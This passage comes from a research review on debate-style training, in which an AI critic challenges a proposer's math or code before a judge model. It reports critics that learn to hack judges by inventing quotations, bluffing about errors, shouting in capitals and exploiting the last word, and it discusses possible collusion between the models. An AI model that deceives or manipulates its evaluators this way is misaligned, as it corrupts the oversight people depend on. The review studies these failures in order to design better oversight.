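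Other remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better led to faster hacking, because the judge's preference often depended on something other than correctness. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and the hacking eventually got worse.

### What the critic learned

Kenton and colleagues told the critic to be an "Honest Broker", which meant confirming correct solutions and raising only errors that changed the answer. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic told to make the strongest case against every solution. The reward had overridden the instructions, since a critic that honestly concedes usually loses its whole reward.

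Some of the critic's objections were good. It pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims in the proposer's work, and the judge found these objections convincing. It also complained about the wording of problems, for example that a question didn't specify whether numbers were real or complex. Such nitpicking rarely won a majority of the judge's votes, but even one vote out of eight earned the critic a reward of 0.125.

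The critic also learned to use bold type and capital letters, and to insist that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Kenton and colleagues write that this sort of judge hacking made the proposer's accuracy collapse when they did not limit the length of critiques. They therefore penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think that without some such restriction, a critic will normally learn to hack the judge. The drawback of the limit is that a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain.

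They are less worried about a critic that lies within the limit, because developers discard the critic after training and keep only the model's ability to write first answers. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. This defence depends on which answers the lies succeed against. If false objections succeed mostly against right answers, the proposer learns to avoid being right, but they do much less harm if they succeed about equally often against all answers.

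In another test, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and used the answer key to reward the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too reluctant to change its verdict. As with the summaries in 2022, a model can recognise a flaw without being able to convince someone else that it exists.

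### When the judge is weaker

Kenton and colleagues tested how much the results depended on the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. The judge often believed it, but the judge's MCC still fell less than it did without a critic.

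Letting the proposer answer the critique helped further. The rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations, but the judge focused more on the mathematics when it read both sides. Its accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge given only the critique. Adding a rebuttal did not help the normal judge further, apparently because the critique alone was enough to keep its verdicts stable.

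The weaker judge was also harder to protect from critics that tried to mislead it. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to lead the judge to the wrong verdict, and these critics kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as before. Telling the proposer to give wrong answers also had little lasting effect, because training taught it to ignore the instruction. These are mild tests, since a model may not give up bad aims acquired in training as easily as it learns to ignore an instruction. The proposer and critic could also collude, especially as they are the same model, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that debate works only if both sides try to win.

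Kenton and colleagues write that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. Wang, whose judges worked without critics, questions whether this gap matters more than the judge's own ability. In one comparison, a judge about six times the size of its proposer was hacked 2.6 times sooner than a better judge only five times the size of its proposer. Across 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones generally accepted fewer wrong answers by the end. These were too few pairings to separate the two explanations, and in all but one the judge was at least as large as the proposer, so Wang hardly tested the case Kenton and colleagues describe.

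### When judges rejected correct answers

At about the same time, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer and critic against each other and got a more worrying result. They used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in both roles, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, and the harder mathematics problems from the MATH collection. As in the DeepMind experiment, the proposer became more accurate. With this judge, it did better than a proposer trained without a critic and worse than one trained on correct answers.

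But in the version with two rounds of argument, the judge's verdicts deteriorated sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer in its first turn and then attacked the solution in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge, the same Qwen model as the debaters, declined similarly but more slowly.

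The proposer kept improving even while the judge rejected its correct solutions, probably because training compares each solution with others to the same problem. In an invented example, half of the solutions are right, and the judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.6, so a right solution scores 0.2 above average. A harsh critic then brings the acceptance rates down to 30% and 5%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but a right solution still scores 0.125 above the new average of 0.175, so training still favours it. The proposer has nothing left to learn from only if the critic persuades the judge to reject nearly every solution.

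A developer who only wants a better proposer might therefore tolerate many false alarms. False alarms would matter much more to someone who relied on the judge's verdicts, for example to decide whether a finished model's answer is safe to use.

Wells and colleagues blame two features of their rules. The critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, so it has no reason to be honest, and it has the last word. They suggest heavily penalizing any critique that the proposer can show is spurious, and having both sides submit their final statements at the same time. They don't yet know whether such changes would solve the problem or critics would find other tricks.

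Like the penalty for bluffing described earlier in this report, this penalty works only if the judge can recognise a bluff. A weak judge that believed an invented quotation might also believe the critic's claim that an accurate rebuttal was false. A program can catch invented quotations by searching the solution for the quoted words. If both sides made their statements simultaneously, neither would have the last word, but each could still put a new lie in its final statement that the other had no chance to answer.

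In the main DeepMind experiment the critic also spoke last, yet the judge's verdicts stayed fairly stable, so having the last word can't be the whole explanation. Kenton and colleagues think the results differ mainly because Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could solve and judge well from the start. To leave room for improvement, Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or very roughly 550 words. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and their training could change all of a model's parameters.

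Easy problems may encourage bluffing. If 95 of 100 solutions are right, an honest critic can win at most five times, compared with 30 times if only 70 are right, and can gain more only by raising false objections. The length of the critiques may matter just as much. Kenton and colleagues had a critic that dominated its judge on their own harder problems until they limited its critiques to 150 words or fewer. Applying the same limit to both sets of problems could separate these explanations.

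### An outside check on the critic's claims

Another solution is to have an outside check, instead of the judge, decide whether each alleged flaw is real. *RLAC* (2025) describes a training method in which a critic names one specific thing that is probably wrong with the proposer's output. For a biography, the critic picks a suspicious claim, and the check compares it with Wikipedia. For a program, the critic supplies a test that the program will probably fail. If the flaw is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the proposer gets 0. If it isn't, the rewards are reversed.

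The mathematical idea is that an answer is right in every respect only if it passes the hardest test for it. If R(c) is 1 when the answer passes test c and 0 when it fails,

the answer passes every test exactly when min R(c) = 1

where the minimum is over all possible tests. Nobody can run every possible test on a program, but a perfect critic would go straight to one that fails. A real critic only approximates this, and an answer that passes its test may still fail another.

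The method needed much less checking than the alternatives. In eight-sentence biographies written by a model with eight billion parameters, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A rival method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but used 5.7 times as many checks. For programs, the method produced a slightly better model on average than a method that ran a fixed set of tests, and it needed about 192,000 tests rather than 7.86 million.

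The next table covers biographies written by a smaller model and shows what happened when the researchers replaced the check's verdicts with random ones or stopped the critic from learning.

| Training method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Random verdicts on the critic's claims | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Real check, fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
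| Real check, trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

When the verdicts were random, training made the model slightly worse. Rewarding a critic for finding mistakes therefore doesn't help if nothing connects the reward to whether the mistakes are real. The outside check also removes the reward for rhetoric, because writing in capital letters doesn't affect whether Wikipedia supports a claim. The critic has to supply something that others can test, as in a bug bounty.

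The outside check has its own errors and gaps. For programs, it relied on a simulated solution, which could contain mistakes. For biographies, a critic that is rewarded only for claims that can be checked against Wikipedia has no incentive to report that a biography omits something important or gives a misleading impression. The test was also small, using biographies of 120 people for training and 50 for evaluation.

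### Does the critic need to learn?

An untrained critic would take less compute and could not learn to hack the judge. In *RLAC*, a proposer trained against a fixed critic wrote biographies with a high share of correct facts, but it did so partly by writing less, and the biographies contained fewer correct facts than before training. On programs, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, as the proposer learned to work around the critic's habits. For a critic that kept learning, the share stayed above 39%. The final difference in programming accuracy was small, at 93.3% against 92.1%.

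Kenton and colleagues also found, in preliminary trials, that fixed critics were no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that includes Gould and colleagues, got a different result in 2026 using a substitute for training that takes less compute. They sampled 50 solutions to each problem from Claude Sonnet 4.6, then 50 critiques of each solution, and had a weaker model, acting as judge, score every combination. They could then imitate training by picking the solutions that the judge scored highest, or the critiques that lowered a solution's score most.

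The strength of this selection depends on n, the number of solutions from which one keeps the best. If a solution ranks kth from the bottom in a pool of N, the chance of choosing it is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

In a pool of 50 candidates, the one the judge rates highest has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. Changing n separately for solutions and critiques let the researchers see which kind of selection improved accuracy.

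The experiments covered 28 programming problems, formal proofs and visual puzzles. On the programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge scored highest lowered accuracy, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. Adding a critic reversed this, even without selecting among its critiques. Also choosing the most damaging critiques made no detectable difference. A rebuttal improved accuracy on programs and puzzles but reduced it on proofs, where giving the proposer more reasoning time helped more than debate.

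Arcadia Alignment doesn't regard this as proof that training a critic is pointless, because noise would have hidden small effects. The method also treats each problem separately, whereas in real training a proposer can discover a trick on one problem and use it on all the others. Kenton and colleagues found that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does, presumably because the judge has the same weaknesses every time. The same is true of a fixed critic, but the proposer can learn its weaknesses only over a long training run. This could explain why fixed critics looked adequate in Arcadia's test but not in the other two.

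### What could replace the answer key?

Critics are most needed for tasks that have no answer key or reference source, such as open-ended research. One proposal is to have another AI model check the critic. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to find mistakes in mathematical proofs and used a second stage, meta-verification, to check whether the reported mistakes were real. This greatly reduced the number of invented mistakes. The system then used more computing power to check proofs that were hard to judge, which let it label new training examples without human help. The resulting model reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

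*ScalePRM* (2025) likewise trains without ground truth by having one model critique another's step-by-step verification. The second model can verify a step itself and compare the results. This resembles Zhou's remedy of making a judge solve the problem first, and probably fails in the same way when neither model can tell whether a step is valid.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has experts mark the errors in a set of training proofs. An AI model then compares a critic's objections with the experts' notes, so the experts don't have to read every critique. The model is instructed not to regrade the proof. It also checks whether the proof contains what the critic attributes to it, which should catch invented quotations. The hope is that a critic trained this way stays honest on proofs that no expert has marked.

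A hard question can also be broken into parts that a judge can check. In prover-estimator debate, for example, an estimator gives a probability for each part of the prover's argument. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models to debate this way on questions about long passages. Larger AI models supplied the ground truth for the simplest claims. The estimator's penalty for each claim was (y − p)², where p is the probability the estimator gave and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it isn't, so always answering 50% gives a penalty of 0.25 per claim.

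Neither side learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate its probabilities were all close to 50%. The prover hardly changed during training and often split a claim into parts that were barely related to it. Guan and Hou conclude that incentives which work in theory may not be learnable in practice, and that the failure was not merely a matter of scale. That second claim is hard to establish from their experiment, because the main models had only one billion parameters and the debates were short. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better after longer training, but they are small too. If the prover never learned to play the game, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the game rewards honesty. Guan and Hou also didn't test the obfuscated arguments that the method is supposed to defeat.

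Kenton and colleagues suggest studying tasks without an answer key by training small models with a small judge, then measuring the result with a stronger judge in place of ground truth. A company training the world's strongest model has no stronger judge. Kenton and colleagues think people would then design the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of grading each answer.

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT using planted flaws, which provide some ground truth for almost any kind of work. A developer could hide a mistake in a research report and reward the critic for finding it, even if nobody knows whether the rest of the report is right. McAleese and colleagues caution that the bugs people plant differ from those models make by accident. Planted flaws also show how often a critic misses flaws better than they show how often it raises false alarms. If the critic objects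 to another part of the report, it may have invented a flaw or found one nobody had noticed, and an expert would have to find out which.
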